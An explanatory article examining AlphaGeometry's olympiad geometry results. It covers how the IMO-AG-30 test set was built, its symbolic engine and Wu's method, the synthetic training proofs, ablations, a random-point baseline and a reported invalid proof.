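# AlphaGeometry: olympiad geometry from synthetic proofs, and what the result shows about training data

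## Olympiad geometry, the 30 test problems and the reported score

AlphaGeometry is a computer program that proves theorems in plane geometry, the school geometry of points, lines and circles. Researchers at Google DeepMind and New York University built it. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024), published in Nature on 17 January 2024, describes the program and its test on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known mathematics contest for school students. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the problems, while the strongest earlier program in the comparison solved ten.

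The press reported the result the same day, under headlines such as Kahn's *Google DeepMind AI software makes a breakthrough in solving geometry problems* (2024) in Fortune. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGeometry*, Trinh and Luong (2024) compared the system's 25 solved problems with an average of 25.9 for human gold medallists. They also quoted the Fields Medallist Ngô Bảo Châu, who found it "stunning that they could make it work".

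AlphaGeometry was also news because of its training data. Its neural network learned from 100 million proofs generated by a program, with no problems or proofs written by people. If this method works in other fields, a shortage of human-written examples need not hold AI back, and Trinh and Luong hoped for something like this. Whether the score of 25 supports that hope depends on what the score counts and how much of it is due to the network.

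### What an olympiad geometry problem asks

An olympiad has six problems, and typically two of them are geometry. A geometry problem describes a figure, and the contestant has to prove some further fact about it, such as that three points lie on one line or that two angles are equal. Markers score the written argument out of 7 points.

Trinh and colleagues use a much easier example to show where the difficulty lies. The task is to prove that if a triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, its angles at B and C are also equal. AlphaGeometry's rules of deduction cannot prove this from the triangle alone. Adding the midpoint D of BC and joining it to A creates two triangles, ABD and ACD, with AB = AC, BD = DC and the side AD in common. Triangles with three matching sides have matching angles, so the angles at B and C are equal.

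The point D is an auxiliary construction, meaning that the problem never mentions it but the proof needs it. Understanding AI's *A DeepMind AI rivals the world's smartest high schoolers at geometry* explains that a program can solve simple problems by brute force, repeatedly listing everything that follows from what it already knows until it reaches the conclusion. This method fails when the proof needs new points, because there are endless midpoints, intersections and circles to add, each one allows still more, and nearly all of them are useless. Researchers have worked on how to choose auxiliary constructions since 1959, mostly by writing rules for when to add which ones.

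AlphaGeometry combines a symbolic deduction engine with a small language model. The engine uses fixed rules to derive every fact it can from the premises. If it doesn't reach the conclusion, the language model adds a point to the figure and the engine runs again. For the third problem of the 2015 olympiad, this loop added three points and produced a 109-step proof.

A language model has to learn its suggestions from examples, and in geometry hardly any existed in a form that a program could check. Such proofs are usually written in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program verifies every step. Trinh and colleagues attribute the lack of geometry proofs in Lean to "translation difficulties unique to geometry". Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026) give an example in *MechGeo*. "D lies on BC" can mean that D is anywhere on the infinite line, or on the segment, or strictly between B and C.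 A person looking at the diagram never notices the ambiguity, but whoever writes the formal statement has to choose one meaning. Older languages made specifically for geometry avoid some of this trouble but can't express many human proofs, which use tools such as complex numbers.

Joseph Myers, who had put an olympiad geometry problem into Lean, thought this explanation was exaggerated. In van Doorn's discussion thread *AlphaGeometry* (2024), on a chat server for Lean users, he argued that geometry is not uniquely hard to formalise, but that olympiad geometry is a large body of knowledge outside university mathematics and few people had bothered to encode it. His problem alone had needed about 200 separate additions to Lean's library.

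On either account the proofs were missing, and they stayed scarce for some time. According to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, gaps in the library made it impractical even to state many olympiad questions when DeepMind developed AlphaProof, its Lean-based prover. *LeanGeo*, a collection from August 2025, came with 43 verified solutions, two of them to IMO problems. A year later Shen and colleagues, working with current language models, published Lean-checked proofs of 44 IMO geometry problems. Translating problems into Lean was still their system's main weakness. Of 43 older problems that it translated automatically, 14 were false as stated, and experts had to correct them before the system could prove them.

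### How the team made IMO-AG-30

Trinh and colleagues used a small language from earlier geometry software instead of Lean. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) count nine kinds of statement in this language. They cover equal lengths, perpendicular and parallel lines, points on a common line or circle, equal angles and ratios, and angles or ratios with a given value. The isosceles problem can be written in one line. The language cannot express inequalities or problems about an arbitrary number of points.

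The team could express 75% of the IMO's non-combinatorial geometry problems since 2000 in a formal language. Trinh translated them by hand to create IMO-AG-30, a test set of 30 problems from the olympiads of 2000 to 2022.

The 30 test problems come from 28 olympiad problems, two of which were split into two entries each because the software could handle only one goal at a time. LMCRC's *imo_ag_30*, part of the documentation of a later geometry solver, lists them by name. Problem 2 of 2002 asks for a proof that a certain point is the incentre of a triangle, where the lines halving its three angles meet. Trinh made one entry for each of two such lines. The other split problem is Problem 1 of 2008, where AlphaGeometry solved one half and scored a full point for it. LMCRC also names three problems that look expressible but are absent, possibly because their figures impose more conditions than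 the software could build a diagram from.

Some translations are easier than the originals. In the 2002 problem, a certain angle is below 120 degrees, and a contestant needs this condition to show that the point is the incentre and not an excentre, a similar point outside the triangle. The language cannot express the condition, so the translated task is to prove that the point is one or the other. Myers noted in the Lean discussion that a contestant who ignored the condition could get at most 6 of the 7 points. In problem 1 of 2004, the point must lie between B and C in the original, but only on the line through them in the translation.

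Heather Macbeth, who had read the paper early, went through the whole set with this in mind. Two problems had lost one direction of an "if and only if" in translation. A third asks whether a certain object exists, but the object was given in the translation. She would have subtracted these three and the half-solved 2008 problem from the score, added a few omitted problems back to the set, and called the result "more like 21/32". She still thought the score impressive, and said the system would generally solve the easy geometry problem on an olympiad paper.

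The set does lean towards easy problems. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) collected difficulty ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 from users of a Chinese olympiad-training app. The 30 problems averaged 2.85, while the 409 competition problems they gathered for their own test averaged 3.47.

### The scores

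Trinh and colleagues ran ten solvers on the 30 problems. In the table, DD stands for a deductive database, which repeatedly applies a list of geometric rules. AR is the algebraic reasoning about angles, ratios and distances that the team added to DD, and DD+AR is AlphaGeometry's deduction engine.

| Solver | How it works | Solved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | A general language model writes the whole proof in English | 0 |
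| Full-angle method | Rules about the angles between lines | 2 |
| Gröbner basis | Turns the problem into polynomial equations | 4 |
| DD | Geometric rules only | 7 |
| DD with human-designed heuristics | The same, plus hand-written recipes for adding points | 9 |
| Wu's method | Turns the problem into polynomial equations | 10 |
| DD+AR | AlphaGeometry's engine, with no added points | 14 |
| DD+AR with GPT-4 | The engine, with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
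| DD+AR with human-designed heuristics | The engine, with points from the hand-written recipes | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | The engine, with points from the trained language model | 25 |

Headlines compared AlphaGeometry's 25 solved problems with the 10 solved by Wu's method, the previous best. That is the least informative comparison in the table, because the figure for Wu's method comes from one existing implementation with 48 hours per problem. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) re-tested the method in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* and solved 15. GPT-4's score of zero is also dated, since it describes a model from 2023.

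Comparing the rows that share an engine shows how much the language model adds. With no added points, the engine solves 14 of the 30 problems. Hand-written recipes for adding points raise that to 18. A typical recipe applies when OA and OB are equal and perpendicular, and adds the point C on the far side of O from A, at the same distance from O. Trinh and colleagues gave this version 250 parallel workers and an hour and a half, to match AlphaGeometry's computing power. With the language model, the same engine solves 25. On these figures, the model adds eleven problems over the engine with no added points and seven over the hand-written recipes.

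Duan and colleagues later reported that one of the 25 proofs is wrong. *Author Correction* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which Nature published on 23 February 2024, fixed the spelling of one name in the paper's acknowledgements and did not address the proof.

### The comparison with medallists

To compare the program with human contestants, Trinh and colleagues converted each contestant's marks into fractions of a problem, so that 4 out of 7 counts as 0.57 problems, and added them up over the set. Sinha and colleagues give the resulting averages as 15.2 for all contestants, 19.3 for bronze medallists, 22.9 for silver and 25.9 for gold. The gold medallists' average is equivalent to about 6 marks out of 7 per problem.

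This is a rough measure, with errors in both directions. The program scores one or nothing on each problem, so it gets no credit for a nearly complete proof, which would earn a student a few marks. But the program received problems translated by hand, sometimes with an awkward condition removed, while the students had to read the originals. Students also work alone against the clock. Trinh and Luong reported that AlphaGeometry kept to the contest's time limit, but it did so using four GPUs per problem and a shared pool of 10,000 CPU workers running in parallel.

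The test set is also small. If we treat the 30 problems as a random draw from olympiad geometry, chance alone would move a score of 25 by about two problems either way. The difference between 25 and 25.9 is well within that range, and the difference between silver and gold is only slightly outside it.

In a reply to Myers and others the day after publication, Trinh called the implied comparison with humans "not perfect" and regretted that the press had focused on the chart that included the medallists instead of the table of solvers.

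AlphaGeometry solved both geometry problems from the 2000 olympiad and both from 2015. The researchers sent these proofs to a US olympiad team coach with grading experience, who recommended full marks. That would give the program 14 of 42 points in each year, enough for a bronze medal without solving any of the other four problems. This result is better founded than the chart, though the researchers chose these two years because the program had solved all their geometry problems.

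### Two wider tests

Trinh and colleagues also ran the solvers on 231 problems from an older collection of textbook exercises, regional olympiad questions and famous theorems. AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% of them (228 problems), the engine with human-designed heuristics 92.2% (213), and Wu's method 75%. The order is the same as before, but the set is too easy to separate the top two by much. Nearly 20 problems from this collection also appeared in the synthetic training data, more than the 15-problem gap between the top two. None of the 30 IMO problems did, so the main test does not have this weakness.

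DeepMind reported a harder test in its paper on AlphaGeometry2, the 2025 successor. Chervonyi and colleagues took all 45 geometry problems from the olympiads of 2000 to 2024, restated them as 50 problems, and counted a problem as a failure if a system's language could not express it. AlphaGeometry solved 27 of the 50, and AlphaGeometry2 solved 42. On the same scale, the average bronze medallist scores 27.1, the average silver medallist 33.9 and the average gold medallist 40.9.

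So AlphaGeometry came within one problem of gold on IMO-AG-30, but it is level with bronze when the problems its language cannot express are included. Chervonyi and colleagues put that language's coverage at 66%, or about 33 of the 50 problems. On the problems the language covers, AlphaGeometry's success rate hardly fell, from 25 out of 30 to 27 out of about 33.

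## The deduction engine, Wu's method and what they solve without a neural network

The DD+AR engine alone proves 14 of the 25 problems AlphaGeometry solves, so more than half of AlphaGeometry's score does not depend on training data. Wu's method, an algebraic procedure from 1978, also needs no training data.

### How the engine derives facts

DD, the deductive database, stores short statements about named points, such as "A, B and C lie on one line" or "AB and CD have the same length". Its rules all have the form "if X then Y". For example, if P and Q lie on the same side of AB and the angles APB and AQB are equal, then A, B, P and Q lie on one circle. DD searches the figure for points that fit the "if" part of a rule, adds the "then" part to its facts, and goes through the rules again with the larger set of facts. The search for matches is the slowest part. Looking for similar triangles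 can take time proportional to the eighth power of the number of points, according to Chervonyi and colleagues.

Rules like these are poorly suited to what contestants call angle chasing, which means adding and subtracting angles around a figure until two of them turn out to be equal. AR does this with linear algebra. It represents each line by its angle to a fixed horizontal direction, so the angle between two lines is the difference of two numbers, and two equal angles give an equation of the form a − b = c − d. Taking logarithms puts equal ratios in the same form, so AB/CD = EF/GH becomes log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH.

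Trinh and colleagues illustrate the next step with five quantities and three known equalities. Each equality becomes a row of a matrix, with a column for each quantity:

| Known equality | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a − b = b − c | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d − c = a − d | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| b − c = c − e | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

AR runs Gaussian elimination on the matrix, adding multiples of rows to one another until the unknowns separate. Adding the top two rows gives −2b + 2d = 0, so b = d. Further elimination gives c = 0.5d + 0.5e and a = 1.5d − 0.5e. The result b = d does not depend on the equality that contains e, because a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d each describe a point halfway between a and c. AR then goes through the quantities in groups of up to four and records every new equality that the solved matrix implies.

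DD and AR take turns. Suppose DD derives that AB is parallel to CD. AR adds a row with 1 in the column for the direction of AB and −1 in the column for CD, then repeats the elimination. If this shows that two more angles are equal, DD may be able to prove that four points lie on a circle, which may give AR more equal angles. The loop ends when neither part adds anything new. Everything derived by then is the deduction closure of the premises. Reaching it takes a few seconds to a few minutes without special hardware.

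### Where the engine gets stuck

The loop must end because no rule creates a point, and a fixed set of points allows only finitely many statements. Once the engine has derived every statement its rules can reach, running it longer produces nothing new. In the isosceles triangle, for example, the engine cannot derive that the base angles are equal until the midpoint of BC is added to the figure.

The engine can fail for lack of a rule as well as for lack of a point. Sicca, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Newclid*, rebuilt the engine and studied the five problems AlphaGeometry had missed. One of them, Problem 1 of 2008, asks for a proof that six points lie on one circle. Sicca and colleagues added four helpful points by hand, and the original engine still failed. It lacked two elementary facts: that points on a circle are equally far from its centre, and that the perpendicular bisectors of two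 non-parallel chords meet at the centre. With both added as rules, the rebuilt engine found a proof.

A standard solution to Problem 6 of 2011 constructs a point and then shows that it coincides with one already in the figure. The original engine does not allow two points in the same place, so it cannot use this argument. DeepMind removed the restriction in AlphaGeometry2. The original engine also cannot use Pythagoras's theorem inside a proof.

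Trinh and colleagues describe DD and AR as deterministic, but Sicca and colleagues also found that the engine's proofs changed from run to run. The program draws each figure with random coordinates and, when it compares triangles, checks the drawing to see whether their corners run in the same direction, clockwise or counterclockwise. In the published proof of Problem 2 of 2009, one added point is an intersection of two circles. Two circles generally meet at two points, but the proof doesn't specify which one it means, and some of its steps are true for only one of them.

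### Wu's method, with a worked proof

The Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün developed a different method, which gives every point coordinates, writes the hypotheses and the conclusion as polynomial equations, and uses division to test whether the conclusion follows. *Lecture Notes 2*, from a course at North Carolina State University, applies it to the theorem that the diagonals of a parallelogram bisect each other.

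Put A at (0, 0), B at (u₁, 0) and C at (u₂, u₃). The letters u stand for free choices. The corner opposite A is D = (x₁, x₂), and the diagonals AD and BC meet at N = (x₃, x₄). The letters x stand for values that the figure determines, through four hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Polynomial that has to be zero |
|---|---|
| CD is parallel to AB | x₂ − u₃ |
| BD is parallel to AC | (x₁ − u₁)u₃ − x₂u₂ |
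| N lies on AD | x₁x₄ − u₃x₃ |
| N lies on BC | (u₂ − u₁)x₄ − (x₃ − u₁)u₃ |

The claim is that N is as far from A as from D. Writing out the squared distances and cancelling gives the polynomial g = x₁² + x₂² − 2x₁x₃ − 2x₂x₄, which should also be zero. (The other half of the theorem, BN = CN, works in the same way.)

The next task is to put the hypotheses into triangular form, where each polynomial brings in just one new x. Combining the two parallel conditions removes x₂ from one of them, and combining the two conditions on N removes x₄ from one of those. The result is:

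- f₁ = u₃x₁ − u₃(u₁ + u₂)
- f₂ = x₂ − u₃
- f₃ = u₃(x₁ + u₁ − u₂)x₃ − u₁u₃x₁
- f₄ = x₁x₄ − u₃x₃

Now divide g by f₄, treating x₄ as the unknown. Ordinary long division would need a fraction with x₁ at the bottom, because x₁ is the coefficient of x₄ in f₄. Wu's method avoids the fraction by multiplying g by x₁ beforehand, a trick known as pseudo-division. The remainder is

x₁g + 2x₂f₄ = x₁³ + x₁x₂² − 2(x₁² + u₃x₂)x₃,

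which no longer contains x₄. Dividing this by f₃ removes x₃, and dividing by f₂ replaces x₂ with u₃. What is left equals x₁(x₁² + u₃²) times f₁. It is an exact multiple of f₁, so the final remainder is zero.

In a parallelogram all four f's are zero, so the zero remainder means that the product of g and the coefficients introduced by the divisions is also zero. It follows that g itself is zero as long as none of those coefficients is zero, that is, if u₁ ≠ 0, u₃ ≠ 0 and u₁ + u₂ ≠ 0. These are called non-degeneracy conditions, and the method produces them automatically.

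Two of these conditions are necessary. If u₁ = 0, A and B are the same point, and if u₃ = 0, the whole figure is flat. In either case the two diagonals lie along one line, N can be anywhere on it, and the theorem is false. The condition u₁ + u₂ ≠ 0 is unnecessary. It only excludes parallelograms in which D is directly above A, and their diagonals still bisect each other. It appears because the calculation multiplied by x₁, which is zero for these figures. Ben Lynn points out in *Euclid's Algorithm vs. Euclid's Geometry* that the conditions the method generates are sufficient but may not be necessary.

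Wu's method can decide whether a problem's conclusion holds outside such special cases, provided equations can express the hypotheses and conclusion. This guarantee requires a fuller version of the method than the one above. The slides *Geometric theorem proving* describe this version, which first splits the hypotheses into irreducible components because otherwise a true theorem can leave a nonzero remainder. Trinh and colleagues accept that the guarantee covers all 30 of their test problems. The method also doesn't need the auxiliary constructions that AlphaGeometry uses its language model to propose.

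However, the guarantee sets no limit on time or memory. Each pseudo-division multiplies polynomials together, and for a complicated figure they can become too large for the computer to handle. The resulting proof also shows only that a long calculation ends in zero, which gives a student no idea why the theorem is true.

### The re-test

To re-test Wu's method, Sinha and colleagues translated the 30 problems by hand for JGEX, a geometry program that implements the method. JGEX had no suitable constructions for four of them, which left 26. Wu's method solved 15 of these on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Fourteen took less than five seconds each, and Problem 4 of 2015 took three minutes. On the other 11, the laptop ran out of memory within five minutes.

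Sinha and colleagues don't explain why the same method solved only ten problems in the Nature paper. Lack of time can't be the reason, because the Nature run allowed 48 hours per problem and still solved fewer than theirs did with five minutes. A different program isn't an obvious explanation either, because Trinh and colleagues also cite JGEX as their implementation, though the versions may differ.

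The translations are the most likely cause. The same figure can give easier or harder polynomials depending on which points get the simple coordinates, and Lynn notes that the order in which variables are eliminated affects the speed. Wu's method either finishes in seconds or runs out of memory, so a clumsy translation could easily leave five more problems unsolved. This is a guess, but it has some indirect support. Genevaux and Frieder argue in *Position* that gaps in the documentation of JGEX's problem language can silently limit what users express in it and bias the resulting benchmarks. Their case study is Newclid's version of the language, not the Wu's method experiments.

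Gröbner bases, the other algebraic method in the Nature table, solved four of the 30 problems there. Sinha and colleagues also mention an older master's thesis in which Peter Novotný used Gröbner bases to prove 11 of the 17 olympiad geometry problems from 1984 to 2003. His result makes algebra look stronger, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because he added the non-degeneracy conditions by hand and most of his problems were different.

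The re-test then ran Wu's method in parallel with another solver, stopping when either found a proof. Wu's method and DD+AR together solved 21 problems. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry together solved 27, because Wu's method proved two that AlphaGeometry had missed, Problem 3 of 2021 and the unsolved half of Problem 1 of 2008.

Wu's method's success on the 2021 problem is puzzling. The problem places a point D inside a triangle, which AlphaGeometry's language cannot express. Sicca and colleagues say that the conclusion is false when D is outside, and infer that the engine could never validly prove it. But polynomial equations can't express "inside" either, so if Wu's method proved the theorem from the same hypotheses, the theorem also holds for D outside the triangle, except in special cases. Either Sicca and colleagues' explanation is wrong, or the problem was translated differently for the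 two methods.

### How much the re-test changes

The re-test shows that the published baseline was too weak. Wu's method solves at least 15 problems, not 10, against AlphaGeometry's 25. Its true score may be higher, because four problems were not translated and the re-test was limited to a laptop's memory. Trinh and colleagues wrote that search methods such as DD+AR are known to be weaker than computer algebra, yet in their table DD+AR beat Wu's method by 14 to 10. The re-test result fits their statement better.

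Some of what Sinha and colleagues claim for their score of 21 doesn't hold up. The Nature table already contained a solver with no neural network that scored 18, which was DD+AR with hand-written recipes for adding points. Their lead is therefore three problems, although they describe it as six over any traditional method and call theirs the only symbolic baseline above the average contestant's 15.2. They also call the combination "classic", but AR was new in the Nature paper. Without AR, DD solves seven problems, or nine with the recipes. The tools that existed before AlphaGeometry could solve at least 15 of the 30, and the re-test gives no figure for Wu's method combined with the older DD.

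The score of 27 also needs careful interpretation, because adding a solver can never lower a combined score, and Sinha and colleagues measured the gain on the same 30 problems where AlphaGeometry's failures were already public. Running two solvers side by side is legitimate, and the result shows that algebra and search fail on different problems. But it is weak evidence that the pair would beat gold medallists on new problems, especially as 27 is only about one problem above the medallists' average of 25.9.

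DeepMind replied in a footnote to the AlphaGeometry2 paper, where Chervonyi and colleagues object that the claim of gold-medal performance is based on a subset of olympiad geometry. This is true, but AlphaGeometry's own near-gold score is based on the same subset. Chervonyi and colleagues don't dispute the scores and list both 21 and 27 in their results table. The same table shows that AlphaGeometry2 and TongGeometry, a competing prover, have since solved all 30 problems, including the two extra ones.

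Trinh and colleagues had already made a broader defence in the Nature paper. They wrote that the methodology of computer algebra "is not of interest to AI research" and that AI researchers prefer search because it is more human-like and more general. Chervonyi and colleagues add that a human-like approach is better suited to transfer to other fields. Sinha and colleagues answer that resembling human reasoning and being general are separate virtues, and they expect algebraic methods to be useful in areas as distant as checking compilers.

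This preference doesn't matter for the contest score, because Wu's method counts in full toward how many of the 30 problems a computer could already solve. It matters more for the question about training data, because Wu's method works only on problems that equations can express, and its success doesn't show whether a network can learn from machine-made proofs.

Wu's method reduces how many of AlphaGeometry's solutions need the language model to explain them. DD+AR alone solves 14 problems, and adding Wu's method brings the total to 21. AlphaGeometry missed two of the seven additional problems. The other five are among the eleven that it solved only with the language model's added points, which leaves six that neither the engine nor Wu's method could prove. That number might be smaller still if the engine also used hand-written recipes. Sinha and colleagues did not report results for that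 version combined with Wu's method, but the published totals imply that it would solve between 21 and 25 problems.

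## The synthetic proofs and the language model trained on them

Eleven of AlphaGeometry's 25 solutions depend on points that the language model added to the figure. To teach the model which points are worth adding, Trinh and colleagues generated examples of useful ones by running the engine on random figures and treating the statements it derived as theorems.

### From a random figure to a training example

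A sampling program builds each figure one object at a time, which keeps the premises from contradicting each other. At each step it picks a construction at random from a fixed list, such as taking the incentre of a triangle or placing a point X so that the angle ABX has a given size. The engine then deduces every fact it can from the figure. This set of facts is called the deduction closure, and each fact in it is a possible conclusion for a problem.

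Most facts depend on only part of the figure. The traceback procedure follows a fact's derivation back to its premises, looking for the smallest justification at each step. For an algebraic step, this means finding the fewest known equations that combine to give the new one. In the example with five quantities, traceback from b = d drops the third equality. The fact, its premises and the steps between them make up a problem with a complete proof.

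The engine could solve this problem alone, because every point the proof needs is still in the premises. In the most important step, the program therefore compares the premises the proof uses with those needed just to state the conclusion. If only the proof needs a construction, the program moves it from the problem statement into the proof, where it becomes an auxiliary construction.

Trinh and colleagues illustrate this with the fact that HA is perpendicular to BC. Take a triangle ABC. Let D be the foot of the perpendicular from B to AC, let E be the foot of the perpendicular from C to AB, and let H be the point where BD and CE cross. The proof can run like this:

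1. BDC and BEC are right angles, so B, C, D and E lie on one circle.
2. ADH and AEH are right angles, so A, D, H and E lie on another circle.
3. The first circle makes the angles EDB and ECB equal, and the second does the same for EDH and EAH. Since B, H and D lie on one line, EDB and EDH are the same angle. Therefore ECB = EAH.
4. Turning the line CE through this angle gives CB, and turning AE through it in the same direction gives AH. CE is perpendicular to AE, so CB is perpendicular to AH.

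The proof uses D and E throughout, but the statement doesn't need them, because it can define H as the point for which BH is perpendicular to AC and CH is perpendicular to AB. In the finished training example, the statement mentions only A, B, C and H, and the proof begins by adding D and E. A student given this problem would have to think of adding those two points, but the program already had them because it constructed the figure before the problem.

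Some proofs still contain added points that they don't need. To remove them, the program leaves out each subset of the added points in turn, reruns the engine, and keeps the smallest version that still reaches the conclusion.

Trinh and colleagues sampled nearly 1 billion sets of premises and generated roughly 500 million proofs from them, using 100,000 CPU workers for 72 hours. After they rewrote the proofs in a standard form and deleted duplicates, 100 million remained, of which about 9 million contained at least one auxiliary construction. None of the IMO-AG-30 problems was among the 100 million.

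Most of the proofs are short. Only about 0.05% are longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof on the test set, although the longest has 247 steps. Some well-known theorems turned up by chance, which Trinh and colleagues attribute to the list's ready-made constructions, such as centroids and excentres. Because those constructions come from human geometry, the data reflects some human knowledge about which points tend to matter, even though it contains no human proofs.

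### The model and its search

The language model has 151 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards, and a vocabulary of 757 entries. Each training example is a text string listing the premises, the conclusion and the proof, in that order, and the model learns to predict what comes next. It trained first on all 100 million proofs (pretraining) and then on the 9 million with auxiliary constructions (fine-tuning). The fine-tuning used only these proofs because the model's only task during a proof search is to suggest constructions.

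When the engine can't solve a problem, the model reads the statement and writes a construction, such as "construct point X so that ABCX is a parallelogram". It makes 32 suggestions at a time, and the engine tries again with the new points. If the engine still can't reach the conclusion, the program keeps the 512 candidates that the model rates most probable and adds another point to each in the next round. This technique, called beam search, runs for up to 16 rounds, which allows at most 512 × 32 × 16 = 262,144 suggestions per problem.

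### What the ablations show

Trinh and colleagues also tested weaker versions of the system on the 30 problems:

| Version | Solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 25 |
| No fine-tuning | 23 |
| No pretraining | 21 |
| 20% of the training data | 21 |
| 8 candidates kept instead of 512 | 21 |
| 2 rounds instead of 16 | 21 |

These differences are small for such a short test. If two equally good versions got different results on four problems, one of them would solve all four about one time in eight.

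Trinh and colleagues conclude from the pretraining result that learning to predict the engine's deductions helps the model choose points. This is plausible, because whether a point is useful depends on the engine's rules. An engine with a built-in rule that the three altitudes of a triangle meet would not need D and E in the example above. But the version without pretraining was trained for only 1 million steps, compared with 11 million for the full system, so the amount of training could also explain the gap.

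In *GenesisGeo*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) later trained a 2-billion-parameter model on a million synthetic problems and paired it with their own engine. The system solved 27 of the 30 problems with either pretraining or fine-tuning alone, and 29 with both. On a larger set of 95 olympiad problems, it solved 52 with pretraining alone, 57 with fine-tuning alone and 63 with both. Both stages therefore seem to help, though neither is essential.

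The amount of data matters less than one might expect from the figure of 100 million. AlphaGeometry solved only four fewer problems when it trained on a fifth of the data. *Euclid-Omni* (Li, Bi and colleagues, 2026) solved 22 problems after training on just 100,000 synthetic ones. However, it started from a 7-billion-parameter model that was already good at mathematics. Its engine also solves 16 problems with no added points, so the training accounts for at most six. General models without such training did worse. AlphaGeometry's engine solved 17 problems when GPT-4o suggested points, and also 17 when Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

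The result with two rounds is the most informative because it shows that 21 of the 30 problems need at most two added points, one per round. Of those 21, 14 need none. A language model may not have to be very good to guide a search for one or two points.

Sicca and colleagues play down the model for a different reason. Its lead over hand-written recipes is 23 percentage points on the 30 IMO problems but only 6.5 on the larger set of 231, which they consider more representative. The smaller lead understates the model's contribution, because the recipes left only 18 of the 231 problems unsolved and AlphaGeometry cut that number to three.

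### Random points instead of a language model

Trinh and colleagues compared their model with hand-written recipes and with GPT-4, but did not report a test with random points. Duan and colleagues ran one, released the results in December 2025, and published the paper in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology.

Their program makes up to 4,096 attempts at each of the 30 problems. Each attempt adds points to the figure in six rounds and then runs a deduction engine once. Their engine solves 15 problems with no added points and 25 with points chosen at random, the same number as AlphaGeometry. The whole test ran on a single 64-core machine with no neural network.

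Duan and colleagues then improved on purely random choice with a method they call HAGeo. It uses the figure's coordinates to look for special points, such as the intersection of three lines or a midpoint that lies on an existing circle. For example, if the altitudes of triangle ABC meet at H, the midpoint of AH lies on the circle through the midpoints of the three sides, so HAGeo would consider adding it. In each round the program lists all such points, along with some random ones, and picks from the list at random. HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems, and an IMO gold medallist checked the proofs.

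Duan and colleagues also compared AlphaGeometry, random points and HAGeo on their larger set of 409 problems. Random points and HAGeo had 2,048 attempts per problem:

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3–4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 |
| 4–5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 |
| 5–6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 6–7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 |

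The random-point method solved 27 more problems than AlphaGeometry, and the entire difference comes from problems rated below 4. Each solved 15 of the harder problems. HAGeo solved more than either at every difficulty level. With 8,192 attempts, the random-point method solved 218 problems and HAGeo solved 287.

### The invalid proof

Duan and colleagues found that AlphaGeometry's proof for Problem 1 of 2020 is wrong. Step 9 combines a fact about the angle ONM with a fact about the angle ONE, as if the two angles were the same. That would require M, N and E to lie on one line, which no earlier step proves. Without this proof, AlphaGeometry's score is 24.

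DeepMind appears not to have answered the report in public, and later papers still give the score as 25. Zhu and colleagues list the 2020 problem among AlphaGeometry's successes. The available evidence favors 24. The theorem is not in doubt, and the GenesisGeo system has solved the problem.

One bad proof out of 25 hardly changes the comparison with other solvers, but it raises the question of whether the other 24 are correct. *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (2026) points out that there is no formal proof that AlphaGeometry's engine derives only true statements (soundness). The olympiad coach who recommended full marks graded only the solutions from 2000 and 2015.

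Some of the alarm about the engine's rules has been excessive. In a 2025 discussion among Lean users, *AlphaGeometry doesn't have a secure foundation*, one participant began listing rules they thought were false, then realised that they had misread the engine's notation for angles. Their other complaint, that the engine uses a drawing to check orientation, still holds.

The same engine generated the training data, so some of the 100 million proofs may contain similar errors. These probably affect the model little, since it only has to suggest useful points. The greater risk is at test time, when the engine determines whether a proof is complete. Competing systems share this risk. Duan and colleagues report a manual check only for HAGeo's proofs of the 30 IMO problems, so the scores on the 409 problems depend on the engines being correct.

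### The missing control

The random-point result leaves open how much the language model contributed, because Duan and colleagues changed the engine as well as the source of the points. Their engine averages 1.75 seconds on the 30 problems, while AlphaGeometry's averages 42.77 seconds on the same machine. Each run had a limit of 60 seconds, which the slower engine could easily exceed once a figure had extra points.

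The engine built by Chervonyi and colleagues also lets two points coincide, unlike AlphaGeometry's. In their example, the goal is to show that two lines a and b cross on a certain circle. It can be easier to add the point X′ where a meets the circle, prove that X′ also lies on b, and conclude that X′ is the crossing point. AlphaGeometry cannot complete such a proof even if its model generates the right point.

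AlphaGeometry was also handicapped on the 409 problems because Duan and colleagues cut its search to 16 candidates, 64 suggestions for each and eight rounds, to fit the time limit on their machine. That allows at most 8,192 suggestions, a thirty-second of the original number. The cut is fair for finding the best solver for one ordinary machine, but the resulting score of 177 does not measure the system in the Nature paper. The score is also sensitive to the settings. Zhu and colleagues ran AlphaGeometry on 404 of the same problems with 512 candidates but only four rounds, and it solved 112.

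A proper test of the language model would use one engine and give it the same number of attempts with points proposed by the model and with random points. Trinh and colleagues could have run this test, because the program that sampled their training figures could also have supplied the random points. The closest comparison they made was with hand-written recipes, which the model clearly beat. But random points on Duan and colleagues' engine also beat the recipes, so the recipes may have been a weak baseline.

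The published figures allow a rough version of the test. With eight candidates, AlphaGeometry can make at most 8 × 32 × 16 = 4,096 suggestions, and it solved 21 problems, seven more than its engine solves alone. Duan and colleagues' engine solved ten more problems with 4,096 attempts at adding random points than it solves alone. This comparison gives no sign that the learned suggestions are better than random points, but the two engines are different, and each random attempt adds several points at once.

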